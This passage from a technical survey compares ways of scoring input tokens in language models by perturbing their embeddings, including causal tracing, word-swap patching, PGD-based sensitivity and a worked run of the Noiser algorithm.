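An older rule does take the embeddings into account. It comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which uses a method called causal tracing to find where a language model recalls a fact. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first, normal run, the model answers "Seattle". The second run adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which damages the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the right answer comes back, that vector probably carried the information.

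Meng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3σ to each number in the embedding, where σ is the standard deviation of the embeddings over a sample of text. They tested this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, around the 15th layer, raised it to 15.0 per cent.

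In a simplified model, every coordinate of every embedding is an independent random number with standard deviation s. The difference between two such numbers has a standard deviation of √2·s, so two random tokens in d dimensions lie about √2·s·√d apart. Noise of three standard deviations has a length of about 3s√d. With 4,096 dimensions, these distances are about 91s and 192s, so the noise moves an embedding about twice as far as swapping the word for a random one would.

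Even so, the noised point remains nearest to its original token, at a distance of 192s compared with about 212s for a typical other token. For a typical other token to become nearer, the part of the noise pointing towards it would have to exceed 45s, which is 15 times its standard deviation of 3s. This essentially never happens, even with 100,000 tokens. A token at a fifth of the usual distance from the original would be nearer to the noised point about once in 800 draws.

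The noised point also leaves the region the tokens occupy. In this simplified model, real tokens lie about 64s from the centre of the cloud, and noised ones about 202s.

The effect of such a vector on the model depends on more than its distance from the original embedding. GPT-2 and most later models rescale a vector to a standard size before each layer processes it. If the centre of the cloud is at the origin, rescaling the noised vector to the length of a real embedding leaves it about 75s from the original, less than the 91s of a random swap. The first layer's input may therefore be no further from the original than it would be with a wrong word. However, the full-length vector also stays in the running total to which every layer adds its output. That total now starts about three times as long as usual, so the outputs of later layers make up a smaller share of it. Swapping in a wrong word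 would not have this effect.

Real embeddings are less regular than the simplified model assumes. Related words cluster together, some directions vary much more than others, and the centre of the embeddings need not be at the origin. Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise on GPT-2 XL, and the results suggest that these irregularities matter. In this table, the lengths come from the simplified model and the effects come from their experiments.

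| Noise | Length compared with a random word swap | Effect on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1σ | 0.7 times | Very small |
| Uniform, between −3σ and 3σ | 1.2 times | Large enough for tracing, but smaller than at 3σ |
| Gaussian, with the mean and covariance of real embeddings | About 0.7 times, if the mean is short | Large enough for tracing, but smaller than at 3σ |
| Gaussian, 3σ | 2.1 times | Probability falls from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent |

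Noise of 1σ is equally strong in every direction. Noise with matched covariance is strongest in the directions along which real embeddings differ most, and it did far more damage, though the two may have been about the same length. The comparison is not clean, because the matched noise also adds the average embedding to every token. Still, it makes sense that a model would be more sensitive to changes in directions that distinguish one word from another, and a limit on the length of the noise doesn't take direction into account.

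Meng and colleagues also reported settings, chosen "to match embedding magnitudes", for two larger models. For GPT-J, each number in the noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, which gives a length of 0.025 × 64 = 1.6. That noise was meant to destroy the model's answer. The L2 rule's noise is supposed to be safe, yet for GPT-J it would have length 1, more than half as long.

### Large noise compared with a matched real word

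Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, asked whether causal tracing would give the same results if the prompt were corrupted with real words instead of noise. They compared adding noise of three standard deviations with replacing the key tokens with the same number of similar ones, which keeps the prompt as ordinary as the original.

Zhang and Nanda's first test used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). They damaged the subject in GPT-2 XL, either with noise or by swapping the names, and then restored the outputs of several neighbouring layers at the subject's last token. When they restored five layers at a time, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swaps. Across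 different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The two methods therefore give different results, but this test doesn't show which is right.

A second test examined the internal workings of a smaller model, GPT-2 small, more closely. The prompts were sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out much of how the model does this using its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Heads called name movers copy the name they attend to, and S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the name that occurs twice.

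Zhang and Nanda perturbed only the second "John". Swapping it for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. On 500 normal prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. Swaps preserved this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. With noise, the attention was split between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. They take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

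The split is weak evidence on its own. With the second "John" unreadable, the prompt no longer shows which name occurs twice, so a model working normally might also divide its attention. A fairer comparison would replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Carol", which would make the answer equally ambiguous while using a real word.

Their next step is more convincing. They restored the S-inhibition heads to their normal values and measured the logit difference, which is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Restoring the heads brought it to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. If the noise had only hidden the name, supplying the missing signal should have repaired the answer about as well as it did after a swap, so the noise probably disturbed something else too.

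Noise also made one head in the first layer look harmful, although earlier work had found that the head helps by signalling a repeated name. This head reads the noised embedding almost directly, so the noise may have stopped it from working. On another task, in which GPT-2 small completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", noise and swaps picked out mostly different heads. The heads found with swaps matched those from earlier, more careful studies much better.

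But large noise does not always exaggerate the peaks. When GPT-J solved addition and subtraction problems, the swaps produced peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence that noise takes the model out of distribution "tentative", and they do not claim that earlier results based on noise are illusory.

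They conclude that swapping in a matched real word keeps the model in distribution and that adding large noise probably does not. A well-chosen swap gives plausible text and real embeddings, and there is little reason to doubt that the computation is ordinary. Noise of three standard deviations certainly does not give real embeddings and, on this evidence, probably does not give ordinary computation either. The experiments did not test smaller noise, so they do not show that bounded noise fails too.

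Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar word of the same token length wherever possible, and adding noise only where no such word exists. This is often the case when every token needs an attribution score. "LeBron James" has many possible replacements, but "professionally" and "of" have no obvious ones. The choice of replacement also affects the result. Replacing "LeBron James" with "Don Shula" should greatly reduce the probability of "basketball", but replacing it with another basketball player's name might hardly change it, even though the model relies on the name in both cases.

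Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that comparing two prompts reveals only what differs between them. Changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that deal with political leaders in general or that make the answer a country. This precision is useful for studying a mechanism, but anyone who wants a single score for each word has to decide which difference should count. Adding noise avoids that decision and the need to write pairs of prompts by hand.

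### How sensitive the results are to the noise level

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that noise corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level. They write that the model can still recover the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. The tests on GPT-2 XL support a milder version of this claim, since the effect almost disappeared at a third of the usual noise. Too little noise is a problem for causal tracing because it leaves no damage to repair. In attribution, this sensitivity means that a small change in k could turn seven nearly equal scores into seven very different ones. It might also change their order if some tokens lose their effect on the output sooner than others as the noise shrinks.

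In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise had "not been used much recently" for this kind of work, and they recommended pairs of prompts instead. But the rule of three standard deviations is still used. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to study how irrelevant sentences influence a model's answers. The paper gives a single noise value of 0.3, which implies that the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1, but its experiments cover models from three families (Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia). The embeddings of these models may well differ in spread, in which case 0.3 cannot be three standard deviations for all of them.

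If these figures are right, the scale of embeddings can also differ greatly between models. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as the smaller Llama 3 model, noise of 0.3 per dimension has a length of about 19, and a spread of 0.1 per dimension puts a typical token about 6.4 from the centre of the cloud. Noise of length 1 under the L2 rule would be small in such a model, but it is half the length of a GPT-J embedding.

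In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) follow the rule more carefully and estimate the standard deviation of the embeddings separately for each model. They trace facts in two ordinary left-to-right models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion language models. Even so, the damage to the correct answer varied so widely that they had to express every recovery as a percentage of the damage. Scaling noise to the spread of the embeddings is better than ignoring that spread, but it doesn't make the noise equally damaging.

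Park and Jo also give some reason not to dismiss results based on noise. They checked the location of the facts in the diffusion models with two methods that don't use noise, following gradients and switching off groups of layers. Both pointed to the same early-to-middle layers as causal tracing did. Tracing with noise may therefore locate an effect correctly even if the noise distorts its size, as it seems to in Zhang and Nanda's tests on facts. For attribution, the equivalent would be scores that are wrong in size but still in the right order.

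### Restricting the direction of the noise

The rules so far limit how far noise moves an embedding but let it move in any direction. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) limits both the distance and the direction. Miyato and colleagues had trained models on embeddings altered to mislead the model. Sato and colleagues built on this but wanted perturbations that a person could interpret as one word changing into another.

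Let w be the embedding of the current word and wₖ that of another word. The direction from the first to the second is

$$u_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2},$$

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of such directions:

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k u_k, \qquad \|\alpha\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The training procedure searches for the weights αₖ that increase the model's error the most. If the largest weight for "sport" is for the direction towards "game", we can interpret the perturbation as a step towards replacing "sport" with "game".

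Sato and colleagues use only the ten nearest words to save computation, but the restriction depends on this shortcut. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a weighted sum of the directions to them could point anywhere in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Using ten words confines the perturbation to at most ten dimensions. In the full space, the component of ordinary Gaussian noise within any ten given dimensions has only about 5 per cent of the noise's total length, so most of the noise is unrelated to those ten words. The restriction still allows the embedding to move away from a word, because the weights can be negative.

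Sato and colleagues designed this for training and applied it to models that classify sentiment or detect grammatical errors. They did not use it to produce attribution scores, but one could easily adapt it by moving "sport" some fraction t of the way towards "game", where t = 0 is the original word and t = 1 is a real replacement. This would also solve the problem of scale, because t is a fraction of the distance between the two words and so doesn't depend on how long the embeddings are.

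Points between the two words would still not be real embeddings, so any t between 0 and 1 fails condition (b), as Gaussian noise does. They would at least lie among the tokens and not far outside them. Choosing the neighbours is a more practical difficulty. The nearest words to "sport" are likely to include "sports" and perhaps "Sport". Moving towards these would hardly affect the probability of "basketball", so "sport" would get a low score even if the model relied on it heavily. More distant words would remove more of the meaning, but someone would have to choose them, and the scores would depend on that choice, as they do with matched word replacement.

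## Finding the smallest change that alters the prediction

All of these rules fix the amount of noise in advance and measure its effect. Another approach is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If a tiny change to "sport" is enough to replace "basketball" with another answer, while "the" needs a huge change, "sport" presumably matters more. This approach doesn't require choosing a noise scale, a mask token or a substitute word.

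### The minimum perturbation norm

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* as an alternative to removing features. They object that removal needs a reference value to stand for "missing", and that features close to this value look unimportant. If black pixels stand for missing ones, removing a black dog from a photograph changes almost nothing, so the dog gets a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it. A word whose embedding is close to the zero vector would have the same problem.

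Let x be the input, f(x) = y the model's prediction and S a set of features. The minimum perturbation norm is the length of the smallest change to S that alters the prediction:

$$\epsilon_S^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S.$$

For text, S contains all the numbers in the embeddings of the chosen words. The method rests on two assumptions:

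- If the important features stay fixed, perturbing the others has a weaker influence on the prediction.
- If only the important features can change, even a small perturbation easily alters the prediction.

Each assumption gives a way to test an explanation. The minimum norm should be small when only the top-scored words may change, and large when only the remaining words may change. For a good explanation of the basketball prompt, the norm might be 0.5 when only "LeBron" and "sport" may change and 3 when only the other five words may change (these numbers are invented). The two tests roughly correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively.

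Hsieh and colleagues also search for the set of words that does best on either criterion. A simple greedy search starts with no words and keeps adding the one that improves the norm most, but it misses words that matter only in combination. Their main method, Greedy-AS, therefore tests candidates together with 5,000 random subsets of the unchosen words at each step and uses a regression to estimate each candidate's average contribution. When they perturbed only the top-ranked pixels of handwritten digits, Greedy-AS scored 82.81 (lower is better), compared with 171.56 for simple greedy search and 193.75 for a random ranking.

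Their text experiment used a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions, to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Its accuracy was 71 per cent. The first two columns of the table below summarise minimum norms across several different numbers of top-ranked words. The deletion columns summarise how much of the model's score remains after those words are replaced.

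| Method | Perturb top words (lower is better) | Perturb the rest (higher is better) | Deletion with random vectors (lower is better) | Deletion with zero vectors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 4.60 |
| Plain gradients | 2.91 | 1.97 | 2.57 | 5.28 |
| SHAP | 3.34 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 1.52 |
| Occlusion | 4.04 | 1.74 | 2.07 | 3.81 |
| Random ranking | 7.64 | 1.71 | 2.63 | 6.30 |

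Greedy-AS did best on both of the criteria it was designed to optimize, which Hsieh and colleagues admit may not be surprising. They offer the deletion test as a more objective check, but its result depends on what replaces the deleted words. Greedy-AS does best with random vectors, whereas SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of other words, is far ahead with zero vectors, which it also used to calculate its scores. This supports their complaint about reference values, but it leaves little independent evidence that Greedy-AS finds the right words.

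They also argue that if the worst perturbation doesn't change a prediction, removal shouldn't change it either. This follows only if removal changes the embedding by less than the minimum norm, and replacing a whole embedding may well change it by more.

In a user study, 30 people with a computer science background marked the most relevant words in 30 sentences. Greedy-AS matched their choices best, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for plain gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. In DeYoung and colleagues' terms, this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not necessarily that they are faithful.

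### Sensitivity and projected gradient descent

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, brought the approach to BERT. Their sensitivity measure is the length of the smallest change to the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens that alters the prediction. All other embeddings stay fixed, and a lower value suggests a more faithful explanation. (The "max-sensitivity" that Sarpong and Commey describe is a different quantity, namely how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.)

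Nobody can calculate the exact minimum for a modern network in a reasonable time, so both groups estimate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. This relies on the gradient of the model's confidence, which is the direction in which a small change to the embeddings raises confidence fastest. For a given radius, PGD works as follows:

1. Start at the original embeddings.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's confidence in its original prediction.
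3. Move the chosen embeddings a short step in the opposite direction, to lower that confidence.
4. If the total change is now longer than the radius, pull it back to the radius. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times in these experiments, to see whether the prediction changes.

A binary search then looks for the smallest radius that changes the prediction. Suppose PGD changes "basketball" to another answer at a radius of 4 but not at 2. The search tries 3. If that succeeds, it tries 2.5, and so on until the gap between the smallest radius that succeeded and the largest that failed is small enough. *Noiser* also uses a binary search, but with random noise.

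If a perturbation changes the prediction, the true minimum is no larger than that perturbation. PGD can miss perturbations that would have worked, so a failed search doesn't show that the minimum is larger. The estimate can therefore be too high, and by different amounts for different sets of tokens.

Yin and colleagues repeat the search for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens and report the area under the resulting curve. Because the published figures are areas, readers cannot compare them directly with the length of an embedding. The figures also depend on the scale of the embeddings, so they are not comparable between different models.

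### Attribution scores from the same search

PGD can produce attribution scores as well as evaluate them. Yin and colleagues propose three methods:

- **VaPGD** runs PGD on all the embeddings at once, within a fixed radius, and scores each token by how far its embedding moved.
- **PGDInp** takes the same movement, reverses it and multiplies it by the original embedding (as a dot product). A token scores highly if lowering the model's confidence meant moving against its own embedding.
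- **Certify** calculates linear functions that are guaranteed to bound the model's output within a given radius, then multiplies their weights by the embeddings. It was too expensive for BERT, so they used it only on smaller models.

With a single step, VaPGD ranks tokens the same way as VaGrad, which scores each token by the length of its gradient. Extra steps help when the gradient is almost zero at the starting point. For "A very funny movie", VaGrad gave every token a score of 0.000 or 0.001. VaPGD moved away from this flat region and gave "funny" 0.399, "movie" 0.199 and "A" 0.072.

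Yin and colleagues compared these methods with older ones on BERT and a BiLSTM, using 200 test examples from each of three datasets. Yelp contains reviews, like SST-2, and AGNews contains world and business news. These are the results for BERT, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 sens. | Yelp comp. | Yelp sens. | AGNews comp. | AGNews sens. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
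| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.166 | 1.641 | 0.039 | 1.790 |
| VaGrad | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.273 | 1.034 | 0.251 | 1.041 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.480 | 1.135 | 0.233 | 1.330 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.511 | 1.260 | 0.461 | 1.178 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.285 | 1.022 | 0.256 | 0.995 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sensitivity are better. On every dataset, LIME has the best comprehensiveness and VaPGD has the best sensitivity. On SST-2, occlusion scores better than VaGrad on comprehensiveness (0.498 against 0.371) but worse on sensitivity (0.655 against 0.546).

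The disagreement is larger for the BiLSTM. On SST-2, VaPGD's comprehensiveness was 0.229, not far above the 0.162 of a random ranking, while LIME's was 0.609. But VaPGD had the best sensitivity, at 3.420 against LIME's 4.367, so which method seems more trustworthy depends on the measure.

The results also depend on set size, which the averages obscure. On Yelp reviews, occlusion was better by both measures at finding a small set of influential tokens, and VaPGD overtook it on sensitivity only as the set grew. Occlusion might therefore be the better choice, even on sensitivity, for a reader who wants the two or three most important words.

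Yin and colleagues also tested stability, which is how little a ranking changes when up to four words are replaced by synonyms that barely affect the model's output. On Yelp, the rank correlation was 0.832 for VaPGD and 0.002 for LIME. LIME's low correlation may be partly due to its random sampling, since it used at most 800 perturbed copies to score reviews that average about 120 tokens.

### Absence and small changes

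Yin and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that comprehensiveness measures what would happen if important tokens were absent, while sensitivity measures what would happen if someone changed them adversarially. The two can give very different answers for a simple linear model.

Suppose "basketball" leads the next-best answer by a margin m, and the margin depends linearly on each token's embedding eᵢ, with gradient gᵢ. Setting the embedding to zero reduces the margin by gᵢ · eᵢ. The smallest change that eliminates the margin points directly against the gradient and has length m/‖gᵢ‖. Let m = 2:

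| Token | Length of gradient | Margin lost if set to zero | Smallest change that removes the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LeBron" | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| "sport" | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removal correctly ranks "LeBron" first because its embedding contributes more to the margin. Sensitivity correctly ranks "sport" first because the model reacts more strongly to changes in it. The embedding of "sport" is nearly perpendicular to its gradient, so the unchanged embedding contributes little to the margin.

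The BiLSTM results fit this account. On SST-2, GradInp, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding, had much better comprehensiveness than VaGrad (0.520 against 0.196) but worse sensitivity (4.327 against 3.448). On BERT, which is less like a linear model, GradInp did worse on both measures. Yin and colleagues suspect that gradients close to zero are the cause.

The difference also affects words that count against the prediction. One of their examples is a review containing "hate" that the model rates as positive. Removing "hate" hardly affects the prediction, but an adversarial change to it might turn the prediction negative, so "hate" is important under sensitivity. This might confuse a reader who wants to know why the review was rated positive, but it would be useful to one who wants to know which words could change the rating.

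In another example, "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative. Both words are important under sensitivity, but "hold" ranks below "will" under comprehensiveness. A small perturbation leaves both words in place, but Yin and colleagues argue that deleting one word of such a pair breaks its interaction with the other, so the remaining word looks less important than it is.

### Methods scored on what they optimise

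In the linear model, the smallest change to a set of tokens that alters the prediction has length m/√(Σ‖gᵢ‖²). The best set of any given size therefore consists of the tokens with the longest gradients, which are the tokens VaGrad ranks highest. VaPGD extends the same calculation to nonlinear models. Its good sensitivity therefore follows almost mathematically from its design, and is little evidence of whether it finds the words the model relied on.

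Unlike the measure, VaPGD uses a fixed radius, perturbs the whole sentence and need not alter the prediction. These differences and VaPGD's extra steps seem to matter little. On SST-2 with BERT, VaPGD scored 0.542 and VaGrad 0.546. For the BiLSTM on the same dataset, a t-test found no significant difference between the two in sensitivity.

LIME and occlusion have the corresponding advantage on comprehensiveness, because they set embeddings to zero here and the test replaced tokens with padding. Methods are therefore best compared on a measure they were not built for. The PGD methods were not built for comprehensiveness, but VaPGD beat VaGrad and PGDInp beat GradInp on it for both models and all three datasets, which is modest evidence in their favour.

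An independent test on images was less favourable to Greedy-AS. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) found that it had the best minimum-norm score on all three of their datasets. On handwritten digits, however, it came last of nine methods on both deletion and insertion, the reverse test, which adds the top-ranked pixels first. They attribute its success on the minimum-norm measure to the use of PGD in both the measure and Greedy-AS, which makes both miss the same perturbations. They also note that such methods can need more than 50,000 attacks for one explanation. Greedy-AS was a competitor to their own method, but they used the same random replacement values for deletion as Hsieh and colleagues.

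Yin and colleagues have one test that favours neither kind of perturbation. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", a grammar parser must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". Replacing "a telescope" with "a tail" changes the correct answer, so the final noun should be important. In 100 sentences with this ambiguity, VaGrad and VaPGD tended to rank that noun near the top. This is better evidence than either score, but it assumes that the parser used the noun. Feng and colleagues' Broncos example showed that a model can ignore a word that people consider essential.

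Sensitivity is also limited because it perturbs all the selected tokens together. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) argues that such evaluations should reflect how important each token is, not just whether it is in the top set. Yin and colleagues partly address this with a test on 50 reviews, in which they replaced the top four tokens in the ranking with random ones, starting with the least important. Sensitivity changed more as the replaced token became more important, while comprehensiveness changed by about the same amount each time. But the two metrics were tested on rankings from different methods, VaPGD and LIME, so the difference may be due to the rankings.

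### Why a short perturbation can still be unusual

Yin and colleagues write that small perturbations preserve the structure of the sentence and the interactions between its words. Their parser experiment gives this some support, since the output after perturbation had a similarity of 0.95 or 0.96 to the original, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 after removal. However, the search looks for the smallest change that alters one decision, so we would expect most other decisions to survive anyway. Similar outputs also don't guarantee ordinary computation, as the experiments on detecting noise showed.

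Yin and colleagues present the change to "hate" as a switch to a more negative verb, but PGD isn't constrained to move towards a verb or any other word. That interpretation would require Sato and colleagues' restriction on direction.

The space between token embeddings also raises the problem that Hase and colleagues described for an unseen MASK token. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) makes the general point that models can agree on all real data and still receive different attributions. It also cites earlier work showing that training leaves a network's gradients underdetermined. For example, if we add a term to a language model that equals zero at every token's embedding but is steep right next to some of them, the new model gives the same output as the old one for every possible text, yet much smaller perturbations now alter its predictions.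 Sensitivity scores could therefore differ completely between the two models, even though swapping real words would give both the same scores.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, but it doesn't directly train the model to behave sensibly between token embeddings. PGD searches for the points where the model behaves worst, so if a small change in some direction activates a pathway that normal text never uses, as in Grant and colleagues' pernicious case, PGD will tend to find it. The resulting score reflects a real weakness of the model, but perhaps not how the model processes the word "sport".

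Hsieh and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suspect that SHAP did well on one image test by picking out "adversarial artifacts", features that are easy to attack but have no clear meaning. They concede that Greedy-AS also exploits the regions most vulnerable to attack, but argue that these regions can still be meaningful, and their pictures show it concentrating on the main object. They also found that Greedy-AS's explanations of handwritten digits changed a lot when the input changed slightly. They attribute this to the classifier and suggest explaining a model that is more robust to attack, but that would explain a different model, as with counterfactual training.

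A small perturbation at the input may also grow as it passes through the model. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that token perturbations have more impact in deeper layers, so limiting a perturbation's length at the embedding does not limit its effect as strictly in later layers.

### Worst-case and random perturbations

Random noise is not aimed at a classifier's weak points, but it must be much larger than a worst-case change to alter a prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures robustness to both by the smallest change, within a permitted set of directions, that alters the prediction. Permitting every direction gives the worst case, and permitting only one randomly chosen direction gives robustness to random noise.

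Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard show that, to change a linear classifier's prediction, random noise must be longer than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is because only the small part of a random vector that points along the gradient affects the prediction. With 4,096 dimensions, random noise on one token must be on the order of 64 times as long as the worst-case change. If a worst-case change of length 0.1 altered GPT-J's answer, noise would need a length of about 6.4, more than three times the length of a typical embedding. A real model is not linear over such a distance, so noise that long may alter the answer for reasons unrelated to the gradient.

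Recent work on language models uses both worst-case and random perturbations. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) shifts all the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes a generated response less likely, then looks for the words whose probability falls most. It also uses random perturbations. Both methods are meant to find uncertain steps in the model's reasoning, not to attribute an answer to input words. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) pairs every adversarial token substitution with a random substitution at the same position, a control that attribution studies could borrow. If "sport" ranks first under a worst-case change but near the bottom under random changes of various lengths, its high score may come from a direction in the embedding space that no real text would use.

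## Running Noiser step by step

Noiser, which Ghasemi Madani and colleagues published in April 2025, adds random noise to one embedding at a time and measures how well the model's prediction holds up. It adds noise rather than deleting or replacing tokens because those changes can push the input out of distribution. To limit the noise, it adds only as much as leaves the model's top prediction unchanged.

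The main weakness of the fixed noise scales is that the user has to know how long the model's embeddings are, and this rule removes that requirement. However, an unchanged prediction may not mean that the input is in distribution.

### The algorithm

Steps 1 to 3 find a noise scale, and steps 4 and 5 use it to score the tokens.

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record its top prediction y and the probability of y.
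2. For each token, add noise to its embedding alone and search for the largest k at which y is still the top prediction. This is the token's limit.
3. Take the smallest of these limits, k_min.
4. Add noise of scale k_min to one token at a time, with several different noise vectors, and record the probability of y each time.
5. Score each token by how far the probability of y falls on average.

With ten noise vectors n₁ to n₁₀, the score of token i is

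$$s_i = p(y \mid X) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p(y \mid X \text{ with } e_i + k_{\min} n_j \text{ in place of } e_i).$$

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use ten steps and a precision of 0.001 for the binary search in step 2. Ten halvings shrink a range of length 1 to about 0.001, so these figures are consistent with a starting range of 0 to 1 for k.

### A run on the basketball prompt

Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions gives "basketball" a probability of 0.80. The model's responses in this example are invented.

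The search for "LeBron" starts at k = 0.5, where the model outputs "football" instead of "basketball", so the limit must be lower. The output also changes at 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0313. At 0.0156 the model outputs "basketball", so the search moves up. The output changes at 0.0234 but not at 0.0195, then changes in the last two tests, at 0.0215 and 0.0205. The limit is therefore between 0.0195 and 0.0205, and 0.0195 is the safer figure because the output didn't change there.

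The table shows five of the seven tokens. "Plays" and "of" also have limits above 0.0195.

| Token | Limit | Average probability of "basketball" at k = 0.0195 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LeBron" | 0.0195 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| "James" | 0.034 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| "sport" | 0.061 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| "professionally" | 0.35 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| "the" | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

"LeBron" has the smallest limit, so k_min is 0.0195 and every token receives noise of length about 64 × 0.0195 = 1.25. The ten noise vectors for "LeBron" give probabilities between 0.45 and 0.61, with an average of 0.55, so its score is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

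The limits alone would put "James" above "sport", but the scores reverse that order. This can happen because a limit depends on the strongest rival answer. In this example, noise on "James" moves probability mainly to "football", which soon becomes more likely than "basketball". Noise on "sport" takes more probability away from "basketball" but spreads it over many words, so no single rival becomes more likely until the noise is much larger. The limits also can't rank tokens whose noise never changes the answer, because every such token gets 0.999, the highest value the search can confirm, as "the" does here.

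### Why every token gets the same noise scale

If "LeBron" received ten times as much noise as "sport", a larger fall in probability might only reflect the larger dose. With one common k, the noise has nearly the same length for every token, so differences in the scores come from the tokens and from the luck of the draw. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compare this choice with several others:

| Variant | How it sets the noise scale | Noise scale in the example |
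|---|---|---|
| k_min | Smallest limit, for all tokens | 0.0195 |
| k_max | Largest limit, for all tokens | 0.999 |
| Per-token maximum | A separate scale for each token | 0.0195 to 0.999 |
| L2 norm bound | From the number of dimensions | 0.016 |
| Maximum-norm bound | From the number of dimensions | 0.245 |
| Random k | A uniform random draw for each prompt | Unpredictable |
| Unbounded | k = 1 | 1 |

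In the example, k_max is almost the same as no bound. If the search really does run from 0 to 1, this would happen in any prompt with a single word that the model can ignore. On short factual prompts, the average faithfulness score over six models was 1.81 for k_min and 1.09 for k_max. However, Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Grad-ELLM* that the metrics behind such figures can favour methods with higher average scores.

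A random k still adds the same amount of noise to every token in a prompt, so the tokens' scores remain comparable with each other. But if k is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the noise will usually be too large, because only about 2 per cent of draws fall below the 0.0195 that this prompt can tolerate.

The per-token maximum has the opposite problem. If it means each token's own limit, every token receives noise until the answer is about to change. "LeBron" would keep its score of 0.25, because its own limit is k_min. "James" would receive more noise than before, and the probability of "basketball" might also fall to about 0.55, giving "James" the same score as "LeBron". With noise on "sport", the lost probability spreads over many other words, so "basketball" might fall to 0.20 before another word becomes more likely, giving "sport" a score of 0.60. The ranking would mostly reflect how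 many other words share the lost probability.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues write that only k_min guarantees an unchanged prediction. But by their definition of a limit, adding noise at each token's own limit should also leave the prediction unchanged. These claims would be consistent if each token had a separate limit for each noise vector and the per-token maximum were the largest of them. Noise at that maximum could then change the prediction when applied with one of the other vectors.

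Even at k_min, the prediction is not guaranteed to survive the noise. The search tests k_min directly only on the token that set it. For the other tokens, it assumes that a prediction that survives more noise will also survive k_min. If the second stage draws new noise vectors, the prediction may not survive those either.

### Details that change the result

The starting range of the search strongly affects its accuracy. GPT-J's embeddings have a length of about 2. If the answer changes in each of the first five tests, k falls from 0.5 to 0.0313 and the noise has lengths of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, so half of the ten tests use noise at least as long as the embedding. The remaining five narrow the limit to within 0.001, which is an error of at most 5 per cent for a limit of 0.02 but up to 25 per cent for a limit of 0.004. Starting from a smaller range, or searching on a logarithmic scale, would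 make better use of the ten tests.

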